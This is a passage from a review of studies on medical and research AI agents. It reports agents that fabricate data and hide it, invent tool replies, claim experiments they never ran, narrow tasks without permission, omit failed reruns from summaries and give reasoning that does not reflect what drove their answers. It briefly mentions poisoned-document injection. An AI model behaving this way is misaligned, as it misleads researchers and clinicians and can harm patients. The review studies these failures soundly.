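Controlling the sources makes a poisoned document less likely to reach the model. In every indirect attack that Lee, Jang and Choi tested, the model had already received one, so their results can't show how often a well-run hospital would have a problem. They do show why the hospital shouldn't rely on the model to resist an attack if its source controls fail.

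Those controls also cover only part of what an agent reads. An approved guideline becomes outdated unless somebody replaces it, and checking that it is authentic won't reveal that it applies to a different kind of patient. Letters from other hospitals, scanned documents and old notes enter the record without anyone approving their content, and misleading documents of this kind caused serious errors in the radiology study mentioned earlier. A research agent has even less protection because it must search the open literature to find new trials, so its users can't limit it to a small library.

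### When a patient's tone changes the advice

Patients' messages are another source that a hospital can't approve in advance. Even an honest message can mislead a model if the model responds to the patient's writing style as well as the symptoms.

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, compared five models with ten physicians on three decisions: whether a patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. They used GPT-4o to rewrite patients' descriptions in a more emotional or more uncertain tone while keeping the clinical facts. They also changed or removed the patient's gender in cases where it shouldn't affect the advice.

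On the original patient descriptions, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority judgement 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). Rewriting the descriptions in a more emotional, colloquial tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. Models were already more likely than physicians to recommend unnecessary care, and the rewritten descriptions often made this worse, so the most likely harm is extra visits and tests. Some models also withheld needed care more often.

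A rewrite can accidentally change the medical meaning, since an anxious description may make a symptom sound worse. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on cases in which the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. Averaged over the tone and gender changes, accuracy still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 13.0 points for Qwen2.5-32B. The physicians' accuracy barely changed, but that is partly because the cases were selected for stable majority decisions. The models' losses are more informative, and for GPT-4o they suggest a real but modest effect.

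Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in realistic conversations, reported in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*. They studied 2,053 real conversations with a health chatbot, then built simulated patients whose conversations human graders could barely tell from real ones. Across 1,164 cases graded by clinicians, the patient's communication style could significantly change how urgent four models judged the problem to be. In a conversation, part of the effect may come from what patients leave out, because a terse patient gives the model less information.

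Newer models also adjust at least their wording to a patient's fears. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compared replies to patients with an unruptured brain aneurysm who feared either a rupture or the treatment. GPT-5.4 cited guidelines in 56% of replies to patients afraid of a rupture and 38% of replies to those afraid of treatment. Gemini 3 Pro opened with its recommendation in 4.5% of replies to patients afraid of a rupture and 30% of replies to those afraid of treatment. These differences may reflect good communication, since a frightened patient may need reassurance first, but they become a safety problem if the treatment changes too. The triage studies tested advice rather than agents that prescribe, so they don't show whether a patient's tone would sway Utah's prescription agent, which relies heavily on what patients type.

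## Research agents: wrong analyses and inaccurate reports

Even with sound data and working tools, a research agent can mislead its readers in two ways. It can make a mistake in the analysis and report the result accurately, in which case anyone who reads the code can find the mistake. It can also misstate what it did, for example by describing an experiment it never ran. Readers then have to compare the paper with the code, files and logs from the run, because the methods section itself is wrong.

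### Twenty-seven runs on one eye dataset

Wu and colleagues' study of Moorfields data provides the most detailed medical evidence on wrong analyses. The dataset covers 118,255 clinic visits for macular degeneration, which doctors treat with repeated injections into the eye. The original researchers had measured how long an eye took to reach good vision (at least 70 letters on a standard chart), how long it kept that vision, and how long it took to decline to 35 letters or fewer.

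Wu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 one of three prompts. The first supplied only the data and asked for two research questions. The second named the three outcomes and asked the agent to write and carry out an analysis plan. The third, the most detailed, supplied a finished plan. They tested each prompt in three modes of Claude's software: Chat, which is a conversation; Code, which writes and runs code on the user's computer; and Cowork, which has the most freedom and can choose its own programming language. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 27 runs. Of the 18 runs that called for a full analysis, one failed completely.

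The table compares the analyses of the first outcome with the published analysis. The hazard ratio describes the effect of starting with better sight. In the published analysis, an eye that could read five more letters at the start reached good vision at 1.434 times the rate.

| Runs | Eyes analysed | Hazard ratio for five letters |
|---|---|---|
| Published analysis | 5,978 | 1.434 |
| Aims only, Chat and Code (6) | 5,794 in all six | About 1.44 in the five that gave one |
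| Aims only, Cowork (3) | 5,978, 5,978 and 5,794 | 1.427, 1.329 and 1.427 |
| Full plan, Chat and Code (6) | 5,978 in all six | 1.22 to 1.26 in three, about 1.43 in three |
| Full plan, Cowork (3) | 5,978 and 5,809, one failure | 1.433 and 1.261, one failure |

When the agent was given only the aims, all six Chat and Code runs excluded 184 eyes that the published analysis included. These eyes lay exactly on the boundary of a selection rule, and the agent had used a strict inequality instead of the published non-strict one. For instance, "more than 0" excludes an eye with a value of exactly 0, while "0 or more" includes it. The code ran normally, and nothing in the output showed that any eyes were missing.

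Omitting the 184 eyes had little effect in this dataset. The median time to good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years with or without them, and the hazard ratio hardly changed. But a researcher without a published analysis for comparison could not have known that. In a smaller study, or one where the patients on the boundary were the sickest, the same error could change the result.

With the full plan, the agent avoided this error in seven of the eight completed runs but made another. The plan included an instruction to leave the number of injections out of the statistical model, with the reason, but the agent put it in anyway. In four of the eight runs, the hazard ratio then fell to between 1.22 and 1.26, which made the advantage of starting with better sight look only about half as large as it was. Wu and colleagues suggest that language models copy visible patterns more reliably than they deliberately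 leave things out.

A good plan also did not guarantee good code. Of the nine plans that the agent wrote itself, the two that Wu and colleagues rated best led to the worst analyses. The vaguest plan led to the most accurate selection of eyes. Nine plans are too few to show that planning makes no difference, but a supervisor's approval of an agent's plan is clearly no substitute for checking its analysis.

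### Why repeating the run did not expose the error

Repeating an analysis and taking the most common result can still give the wrong answer. Of the nine runs that received only the aims, seven analysed 5,794 eyes, which was the wrong number, and two analysed 5,978.

The agreement is misleading because the runs were not independent. If each run had a separate 30% chance of making this slip, all six Chat and Code runs would make it less than once in a thousand times ($0.3^6 \approx 0.0007$), and six matching results would be good evidence. But the same model, given the same prompt and the same data, tends to write the inequality the same way each time. The result of run $i$ can be written as

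$$x_i = \theta + b + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\theta$ is the correct value, $b$ is an error that all the runs share, and $\varepsilon_i$ is an error that varies from run to run. The average of $k$ runs is then

$$\bar{x} = \theta + b + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\varepsilon_i.$$

More runs shrink the last term but don't change $b$. In the six Chat and Code runs, $b$ was −184 and the varying error was zero, so a hundred more runs might have shown nothing new.

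A check can catch an error only if it handles the faulty step differently from the original analysis. Stating the boundary in the plan worked in most cases. Reporting how many eyes each rule excluded, and why, would probably have worked too, since it would look odd that 184 eyes were excluded for having values exactly at a cut-off. Letting Cowork choose its own methods helped in two of three runs. A different model might also write the rule differently, though it could have learned to make the same error.

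In separate sessions without any files, Wu and colleagues asked the model about the published study, and it gave the correct figure of 5,978 eyes from memory. The agents nevertheless reported 5,794 and did not mention the difference. This is reassuring in one respect, because it suggests that the agents analysed the data instead of reciting the published results.

Errors shared across studies could also persist in the medical literature. A pooled analysis assumes that studies are independent, in which case different teams' mistakes tend to cancel out. If many teams use the same model and it makes the same error in each study, the pooled result will contain that error too.

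### From a coding error to a clinical claim

The most serious failure occurred in a Cowork run with the full plan. The agent wrote its code in Python, where the published analysis had used R, and the code split each eye's follow-up into too many intervals. The table had 83,088 rows, more than twice the 35,949 in the published analysis.

This inflated the model's concordance, which measures how often it correctly predicts which of two eyes will reach an outcome first. A concordance of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the model is always right. The published figure was 0.749, and the agent's was 0.867. A reader would have concluded that starting vision, age and the other measurements predict recovery much better than they do.

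In the same run, the agent's analysis reversed the effect of starting vision on the second outcome. The agent accurately reported this wrong result, writing that better vision at the start was "paradoxically associated" with a shorter period of good vision. It offered an explanation for the paradox without looking for a fault in the code. A doctor who believed the result might warn the patients with the best prospects to expect an early decline.

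Wu and colleagues say such misleading text cannot be detected without expert review of the code. That seems too strong for the reversed effect, which an eye specialist would probably doubt on first reading. The claim is fair for the inflated concordance, because 0.867 is an unremarkable value.

In one other run, an agent that had received only the aims reached a wrong clinical conclusion. It reported that the drug aflibercept was better at helping eyes reach good vision, although the published analysis had found no difference between the drugs for that outcome.

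A Chat run shows how a coding error can also make a report inaccurate. The agent planned to measure vision in steps of five letters, but its script treated vision as a set of categories and crashed. The agent corrected the script, ran it again, and summarized the second attempt without mentioning the first. Correcting a crash is normal, but a reader who received the original script with the summary would wrongly assume that this script had produced the reported results. When reports omit reruns, readers also can't tell whether the agent tried many versions and picked a favorable result.

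### What the agent did well

The agent was much better at planning and writing than at the details of the code. All nine of its plans chose the right statistical methods. Its estimates of the median time to each outcome were almost identical across all 17 completed analyses and matched the published estimates. It also copied numbers from its output into its summaries with very few errors. Of the 17 summaries, 8 were fully satisfactory, 7 had a minor problem and 2 had serious ones. Most did not present an association as a cause.

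Its 18 research questions scored an average of 4.2 out of 5 for importance and 3.0 for novelty. The more original ones, such as why outcomes differed between ethnic groups, often needed information that the dataset lacked.

The published analysis also had flaws, so the agent was sometimes matching a flawed standard. The analysis used a statistical model that assumes each factor has the same relative effect throughout follow-up, but Wu and colleagues found that several factors broke this assumption. The original code also ignored that two eyes can belong to one patient, which tends to make results look more certain than they are. None of the 27 runs tested for such problems. When the researchers later asked for these tests explicitly, the agent carried them out in 17 of 18 runs.

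The study covers one model and one dataset that people had already cleaned. Messier hospital data would give an agent more chances to make errors.

### Missing data and the pressure to finish

The agents in the eye study always had data to analyse. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested what agents do when something essential is missing. An agent could complete its 33 tasks only by breaking a rule of good research, for example because a data file contained only column names. The correct response was to report the problem. The tasks came from many sciences, and only about five concerned health or biomedicine, including one in genomics and one in clinical logistics.

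Seven models each attempted every task once, for a total of 231 runs. Yang and colleagues found explicit misconduct in 36 of them (15.6%). Their headline figure of 34.2% also includes runs with poor methods but no misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 1 case of misconduct, GPT-5.2 had 2, DeepSeek V3.2 had 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 5, Qwen3.5 had 6, GLM-5 had 7 and Kimi 2.5 had 12. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also lost the 184 eyes, so a model that rarely misreports its work can still get the work wrong.

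Claude's one failure was serious. It was asked to analyse sensor readings from industrial machines, but the file was empty. It reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, invented pumps and compressors, gave their average vibration and temperature, and drew up a maintenance schedule. In another task, Qwen3.5 had no access key for an online service it needed, so it invented the service's reply, including a message number, and analysed that. Kimi 2.5 was asked to turn an incomplete laboratory notebook into a written procedure. It filled the gaps with a centrifuge speed and a solvent of its own choosing and attributed them to the literature. A technician who followed such a procedure could have an accident.

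Yang and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to pressure to finish. They had instructed the agents not to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. To measure the effect, they ran the three missing-data tasks three times with each model, with and without those instructions.

| | With the instructions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Agent made up data | 36 of 63 runs | 35 of 63 runs |
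| Agent made up data and hid it | 13 of 63 runs | 2 of 63 runs |

The instructions made agents much more likely to hide the made-up data, but hardly affected whether they made it up. Yang and colleagues conclude that training has made models prefer to complete tasks even when nobody demands it. That is plausible, because training usually rewards a finished answer more than a refusal, but the experiment didn't test it. Even the gentler prompt asked for a report, and some agents may have meant the artificial data as a demonstration.

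The main results probably overstate how often agents would hide made-up data in an ordinary laboratory. All 231 runs used instructions that forbade the agent to report failure, so an honest agent had to disobey them, and few researchers would give such instructions. The researchers also labelled the runs themselves and didn't measure how closely their judgements agreed. The comparison in the table is more useful than the overall rates, and it suggests the simple precaution of telling the agent in the prompt that an unfinished analysis is acceptable. Naming a failure state in the prompt had a similar effect on agents whose tool calls had failed.

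Agents often mentioned a problem in a limitations section but left the main findings, tables and recommendations unchanged, so someone who read only the abstract or the results would still be misled.

### Papers that do not match the work behind them

Longer projects give an agent more to misreport. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 projects covered fields including quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry, materials science and machine learning for science, but none was biomedical. All the experiments ran on computers, so an agent could do everything itself.

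Nine agents each wrote a paper on every project. They had the original paper with its code and data, internet access, and no time limit, and the researchers restarted them up to five times if their work was incomplete. They also knew the rules in advance, including that every number in a paper they wrote had to match an entry in their logs. A language model, GPT-6-Astra, then checked each agent-written paper four times against a list of integrity requirements.

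| Model | Papers that met every integrity requirement, out of 15 | Share of individual requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0 | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% |

Of the 135 papers, 114 failed, and none met all the scientists' requirements for honesty, completeness and scientific quality. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. Only two papers presented results as computed when the agent had typed them into the code.

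Part of the failure rate comes from strict marking. Each paper had to meet about 18 integrity requirements and failed if it missed one. An agent that met each requirement 90.4% of the time, independently, would meet all 18 about 16% of the time, or in two or three papers out of 15. Claude Opus 5.5 passed on four. But strictness doesn't explain the results in the bottom six rows. When Lee and colleagues lowered the standard to 90% of the requirements, those six models still had no passes, while GPT-6-Astra rose to 13 passes and the other two models to 9 each.

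GPT-6-Astra was both the judge and the best performer, so it may have favoured its own work. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again. The new judge also rated the papers by OpenAI's models the cleanest, which suggests that favouritism does not fully explain the ranking. But it passed 12 of the 30 papers, while the original judge had passed 6. The ranking of companies is therefore better supported than any particular pass rate.

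These results also complicate the explanation that pressure causes false reports, because many agents reported work they hadn't done despite having plenty of time and a clear rule against unsupported claims. Lee and colleagues read the traces of 64 runs and found that in 58 of them the agent had checked its own work too leniently. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched them. It then wrote a second program to confirm that everything had finished, but based it on the launcher's list instead of the plan. The second program reported 41 of 41 experiments complete, and the agent relied on that result in every later review. The check contained the same error it was meant to find, much like the repeated runs in the eye study.

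In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but carried on without fixing it, and in 21 it reduced the scope of the work without permission. These cases are more consistent than the faulty checks with the idea that the agent prefers to finish the task.

### Invented numbers and misplaced numbers

A number that the records don't support may be invented or may be a real result attached to the wrong experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried to find out which is more common in the papers from *Into the Unknown*. They searched the agent's files for the source of each of 256 numbers from 18 submissions.

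The researchers set aside 45 numbers that were settings rather than results. Of the remaining 211, 158 had a correct source, 47 appeared elsewhere in the files, and 6 appeared nowhere in them. After adjustment for how the researchers had chosen the sample, about 81% of unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to something other than what the paper described. In one paper, the agent reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but the files recorded that score for the older method that the new one was supposed to beat. Elsewhere, agents reported a standard deviation as an average, or the result of a single run as the average of three.

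A control test by Alfaqeeh and colleagues weakens their conclusion that misplaced numbers are a bigger problem than invented ones. They changed the last digits of reported numbers so that the new values were certainly wrong, then searched the agents' files for them. The files hold so many numbers that about 88% of the wrong values matched one. Most invented numbers would therefore also match one by chance, and under the study's definitions they would count as misplaced.

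Some of the examples are hard to explain by chance, such as the older method's 0.9992, but others could be coincidences. One agent reported that its method needed 1.57 times as many operations of a certain kind, and the only 1.57 in its files was the number of seconds that a step had taken. The agent could easily have invented the ratio. The data show that misplaced numbers occur, but they don't establish that four in five unsupported numbers are misplaced.

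Finding a reported number in an agent's files proves very little. A useful check has to establish which experiment the number came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files, and rejects a match if slightly wrong values would fit as well. Of the 85 numbers it approved, 78 had the correct source. But it approved only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest were also correct, so a rejection is not evidence of an error. A language model given the same task accepted nearly all the correct numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misplaced ones.

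The program approved 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers and 63% of those in GPT-5.6-Sol's, compared with 8% to 17% for the other models. It approved 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers, although Opus had met 90% of the integrity requirements. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the original judge checked only a few headline numbers in each paper, which Opus reported correctly.

Neither study involved medical data, so their rates may not apply to clinical research, but the same kinds of mix-ups could occur in any field. If a trial report gave the control group's survival as the treatment group's, it would contain only real numbers, and a reader would have no reason to doubt it.

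Fabricated references are already appearing in published papers. *What doctors need to know about AI's rising role in medical research* (Marshall, 2026) cites a study in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in about one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 by early 2026. The increase doesn't show how many of those papers involved agents. References are the easiest part of a paper to check because software can look each one up, whereas only someone who has the files can trace a misplaced number.

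### Whether intent matters

Yang and colleagues use the term "misconduct", which suggests intent, while Alfaqeeh and colleagues use "misattribution", which can be accidental. Some of the behaviour looks deliberate. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to estimate how much advertising raised sales at a company that set its advertising budget from the previous month's sales. It noted in its code that this required a special method, then abandoned that method and reported a return of about 1,099%. The Claude Fable 5 run with the faulty completion check looks careless. A trace can't establish whether behaviour was deliberate, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

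When a doctor relies on a false result, the cause of the error makes no difference to the patient. For example, a dose based on a wrong number is equally wrong whether the agent misplaced the number or invented it.

The cause of an error affects whether anyone finds it. A careless agent leaves logs that contradict its paper, which is how the judge in *Into the Unknown* caught many errors. If the agent also invents a service's reply, as Qwen3.5 did, the logs a reviewer would check contain false evidence. The reviewer then needs records that the agent cannot write to, such as the service's own log of the calls it received.

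The remedy also depends on the cause. Allowing agents to stop made them more open about made-up data, but it would not have restored the four missing experiments, because the agent in that case believed it had finished. Tools such as EviBound, which tie each claim to evidence from the run, could catch both problems if the evidence is genuine. Disclosure probably matters more than the agent's motives, since readers can discard artificial data if the report clearly labels it.

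### Successful projects and the checks behind them

Agents have also done useful research. In *From Benchmark to Bench*, Llompart, Guner and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called MAGI on nine past drug projects, four from GSK, four from Sanofi and one from AstraZeneca. In each, chemists had been trying to improve a promising molecule. MAGI received the starting molecule and four related ones, but not the compounds the chemists went on to make. Over five rounds, it either proposed new molecules itself or directed a specialised design program called REINVENT 4. MAGI ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, like the agents in the eye study.

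MAGI met its target in six of the nine projects. On the main measure of activity in the Sanofi projects, its molecules were similar to the compounds the researchers had held back. The researchers also put 28 questions to four chemists who didn't know which molecules came from the agent. The chemists could not tell the agent's molecules from the held-back compounds, and they found the agent's reasoning plausible but incomplete. With only four chemists, the study could have missed a modest difference.

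However, nobody made or tested the agent's molecules. Software predicted their properties, so "met its target" means that the predicted value reached the target. Llompart and colleagues found that projects fell short where the software's predictions were unreliable, in one case because the target lay outside the range of its training data. An agent that searches for high scores may also find molecules that the software overrates. The researchers ran each condition once and made no comparison with runs that lacked the agent's changes of strategy, so the results don't show how much the agent contributed.

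In the project with the out-of-range target, MAGI switched to a related measure of solubility, and its proposals improved. Lee and colleagues found unannounced changes of goal, among other faults, in their traces. MAGI stores every revision of its goals as a separate version, so a chemist can see and reverse the change.

The best-known success is the Virtual Biotech, a system from James Zou's group at Stanford that *Science* published in September 2026. An agent in the role of chief scientific officer divides a question among specialist agents and combines their findings. *The Virtual Biotech* (Zhang, Eckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest project, in which more than 37,000 agents recorded the outcomes of 55,984 clinical trials. The system then looked for features of the drugs' targets that were associated with success. Drugs aimed at genes active mainly in particular cell types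 were 40% more likely to advance from phase 1 to phase 2 trials and 48% more likely to reach the market. They also had 32% lower rates of adverse events.

No human team could easily read that many trials, and the finding could help companies choose targets. But it depends on the outcomes the agents recorded. Random mistakes across thousands of trials would mostly weaken a real association, but a shared mistake could create a false one, for example if the agents tended to miss adverse events in the kinds of trial that test these drugs. Using 37,000 agents gives little protection against this if they all have the same model and instructions. Comparing the agents' records for a random sample of trials with labels people made independently would measure the problem. The association also doesn't prove that the choice of target caused the success.

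The system has a reviewer agent that examines methods and claims and can ask for more analysis. The paper also went through review at *Science*. Marshall describes one of the system's results as a promising treatment for lung cancer. Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech* is more cautious and presents the system's analyses as hypotheses that need further testing. For lung cancer, the agents proposed a type of drug that carries a toxin to cells with the protein B7-H3, and listed the main risks. For a failed trial in ulcerative colitis, they suggested why the drug had not worked well. New experiments are needed to show whether either idea is right.

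An earlier system from the same group has passed a test of that kind. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* describes the Virtual Lab, a small team of agents that designed 92 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) for researchers to test in a laboratory. If a protein doesn't bind to its target in such a test, repeating the agents' analysis can't change the result.

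## Checking the intermediate steps of a run

A result has process validity if the agent reached it by steps that justify it. Suppose one agent rules out an infection because a test came back negative, and another does so because most similar patients don't have one. If the patient is uninfected, both are right, but only the first conclusion has process validity. A careful investigation can also end in a wrong answer.

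### Correct verdicts reached by prohibited shortcuts

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) measured how often agents reach correct conclusions in unacceptable ways. Clinicians wrote 25 questions of the kind hospitals ask when they review past care, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each question covered 30 patients from MIMIC-IV, for a total of 750 cases. The agent searched the patient's record and a library of guidelines, then answered "yes", "no", "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous".

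For each question, the clinicians also listed three to eight prohibited shortcuts. An agent may not, for example, treat the time of an order as the time of the procedure, or infer that something happened from an administrative code alone. GPT-5.5 then read each report alongside the log of tool calls and marked any violations. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems, each a model with its surrounding software. These are six of them:

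| System | Correct verdicts | Correct, with no prohibited shortcut | Share of correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 71.3% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 70.0% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9% | 65.6% | 11% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.6% | 64.8% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.9% | 20% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 66.5% | 54.1% | 19% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was within four points of the leader on correct verdicts, but one in five of its correct verdicts rested on an investigation that the clinicians had prohibited. The last column probably understates how many investigations were flawed, because it leaves out runs where the agent only skipped a required check. Individual marks are less certain than the totals, because the five judging models disagreed about 16% of the criteria.

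In one case, a patient had cirrhosis and hepatic encephalopathy, a confusion that develops when a failing liver lets toxins build up. The agent had to decide whether the record established what had triggered the encephalopathy. The patient also had fluid in the abdomen. An infection of that fluid is a dangerous trigger, but nobody had taken a sample, so the correct verdict was "lack of data".

Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite verdict anyway, and seven of those stated that the fluid was not infected. In a shorter article, also titled *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026) explain that these systems relied on blood cultures, urine cultures and a chest X-ray, none of which tests the fluid. GPT-5.6-Sol flagged the missing work-up but still answered "no". Three systems gave the correct verdict, "lack of data", but met none of the criteria for a sound investigation. One of them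 reported 0% confidence, so it may have chosen that verdict because it had found little, without noticing which test was missing.

### Correct answers from the wrong admissions

*ClinLens* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to data analysis. Its 126 tasks require an agent to combine a patient's records and notes with heart tracings, chest X-rays and heart ultrasound scans taken at different times, often during different admissions. The agent must submit its intermediate tables as well as its answer, and software compares both with a reference analysis. The best agent, GPT-5.6-Sol in OpenAI's Codex software, answered 68 tasks correctly, but only 37 of its submissions passed every check.

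To find where analyses first go wrong, Zhu and colleagues applied the checks in a fixed order to 1,010 runs. The runs came from ten agents built on two other models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| Check, in order | Runs that first failed here | Runs still passing |
|---|---|---|
| Required files are complete | 78 | 932 |
| Data belong to the right patients | 33 | 899 |
| Data belong to the right admission, stay or examination | 840 | 59 |
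| Data fall in the right time window | 2 | 57 |
| The analysis is sound | 57 | 0 |

Most of these runs failed through misbinding, in which the agent had the right patient but the wrong hospital stay or scan. Some agents linked one chest X-ray to several admissions, which changes the data before any statistical analysis. Others compared two heart scans that were not consecutive, although the instructions gave a rule for choosing them. Few runs failed at the fourth check, but 951 had already failed by then, so the low number doesn't show that agents handle dates well.

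Adding the prediction tasks brings the total to 1,260 runs, of which 194 gave correct answers. Of those 194 runs, 111 had an invalid workflow. The agent used the wrong admissions in 55, built a prediction model that performed too poorly to pass in 51, and broke the rules for making predictions in the other five.

The 55 runs are less alarming than they look. All of them came from one type of task, in which the agent had to name a pattern in hospital admissions. Agents named it correctly in 55 of 60 runs but never passed the check on admissions. Zhu and colleagues also ran a control in which the same two models never opened the patient's data. The models still answered five and six of the 32 admission-level tasks correctly, and no other tasks, so the pattern may have been easy to guess. The 51 failed prediction models are a more general concern, because a poor model will sometimes predict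 one patient's outcome correctly.

The tasks were chosen to be difficult, and no human analysts attempted them. Some of the 840 failures may therefore reflect strict rules that a competent person would also have broken.

### Whether the process matters if the answer is right

For a single patient whose outcome is already known, hospitals should measure the outcome and ignore how an agent reached it. If a doctor correctly rules out an infection, a better reason for ruling it out would not help that patient.

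The difficulty is that the hospital doesn't know the outcome when it has to decide whether to trust the agent. Past accuracy helps less than it seems to, because the accuracy of a shortcut depends on the patients. Suppose an agent always declares untested abdominal fluid uninfected, and a share $\pi$ of these patients have an infection. Its accuracy is then

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \pi,$$

and it misses every infected patient whatever the value of $\pi$. If 15% of patients are infected, it is right 85% of the time, which could pass for a respectable score. On a ward where 40% are infected, its accuracy drops to 60%. An agent that checked for a fluid sample would report that the test was missing on both wards.

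A reviewer also needs a record of the agent's steps. Chatrath and colleagues argue that in clinical work "the investigation is the product", since a doctor can't check a verdict without a documented investigation behind it.

The objection still has some force, because process rules are only useful if breaking them leads to worse decisions. MiniMax-M3 followed the clinicians' process criteria better than Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5% against 56.4%) but gave correct verdicts less often (65.9% against 72.7%). Neither benchmark reports whether agents that take prohibited shortcuts do worse with a different group of patients. Until somebody tests that, a process score is best treated as a reason to look more closely at a system, and can't replace a measure of accuracy.

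### What each part of the record reveals

Someone who wants to check a run can look at four things:

| What to check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | A wrong result, if the right one is known | A lucky guess or a shortcut |
| Tool calls and results | What the agent searched, calculated and changed | Steps it never took, and wrong values from a tool |
| Links from claims to sources | Claims that the source does not support | Facts missing from the report, and errors in the source |
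| Reasoning text | Plans, assumptions and doubts that the model wrote down | Causes of a decision that the text leaves out |

The log of tool calls is the most dependable of these because the surrounding software writes it, so the model can't record a search it never ran. But an accurate log can contain wrong values. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), agents solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that gave corrupted results in 15% of calls. When the researchers replayed the recorded calls in 10,881 traces, every call gave its original result, including the corrupted ones. Replaying a log can therefore confirm that it is genuine but not that its values are correct. The same researchers also tested agents that look up the energies of molecules, where a wrong value is much harder to spot than in a sum that a reader can redo by hand.

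Omissions are even harder to catch, because a step the agent never took leaves no entry in the trace. A reader of the encephalopathy traces would have found reasonable searches for blood cultures, urine cultures and X-rays. Only someone who already knew that the fluid needed testing would have noticed that there was no result for it.

Software can detect an omission only if somebody has listed the expected steps. For each of their 25 questions, Chatrath and colleagues listed three to nine parts of the record that an agent had to search. A search that correctly returned nothing counted as done. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched 69% of the required parts. Kimi K2.7 Code searched 90%, the highest share of any system, but its verdicts were among the least accurate. Such lists are practical for questions that a hospital asks repeatedly, but a physician with an unusual request has no list and has to work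 out which steps the agent skipped.

A run can also fail even when each step passes a test, as with the brain scans aligned from the same date. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers on validating agents, concludes that testers have to examine whole runs in context because failures often arise from how the planner, memory and tools work together.

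### Links from claims to sources

Source links like those in Scout and EviSearch are the quickest way to check a report, but they can fail in several ways, which Chatrath and colleagues measured separately.

Agents rarely invented record identifiers. Between 98.5% and 100% of those they cited came from data they had retrieved. The cited evidence supported 87% to 97% of the claims. Most of the remaining claims went further than their evidence, and fewer contradicted it. Citations to guidelines were much less reliable. Almost all pointed to a real passage, but only 47% to 81% of those passages supported the claim, depending on the system.

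A report can pass all these checks and still leave out something important. The evidence supported 97% of GPT-5.6-Sol's claims and 88% of Claude Opus 5's, but GPT-5.6-Sol reported only 77% of the findings that the clinicians required, compared with 84% for Opus. A hospital that compared the two by checking the links in their reports would prefer GPT-5.6-Sol and might not notice that it had left out more. Agents cited an even smaller share of the guideline documents that applied to a case, between 41% and 70%.

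### Whether the stated reasoning is the real reasoning

Reasoning text is useful for learning why an agent did something only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer or action.

Experiments since 2023 have raised doubts about whether a model's stated reasoning shows what led to its answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael et al., 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The models began to choose A more often, even when it was wrong. Their explanations argued for the wrong answer on its merits and did not mention the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models by adding hints about the answer to the questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases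 and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now well out of date, and newer ones may disclose more.

More recent work has applied such tests to medical questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi and colleagues asked three commercial models to answer 100 medical exam questions and write out their reasoning. They then removed one step of the reasoning at a time, asked again, and counted the step as a cause of the answer if the answer changed. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), removing a step changed the answer only about 10% of the time, and it corrected a wrong answer about as often as it made a right answer wrong.

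The other 90% of steps may still have influenced the answer. Suppose a model writes that a patient's potassium is high, and two steps later that spironolactone has raised the potassium. Deleting either sentence leaves the information in the other, so neither counts as a cause, although deleting both might change the answer. *A rubric landscape* raises the same problem and notes that the study covered only multiple-choice questions.

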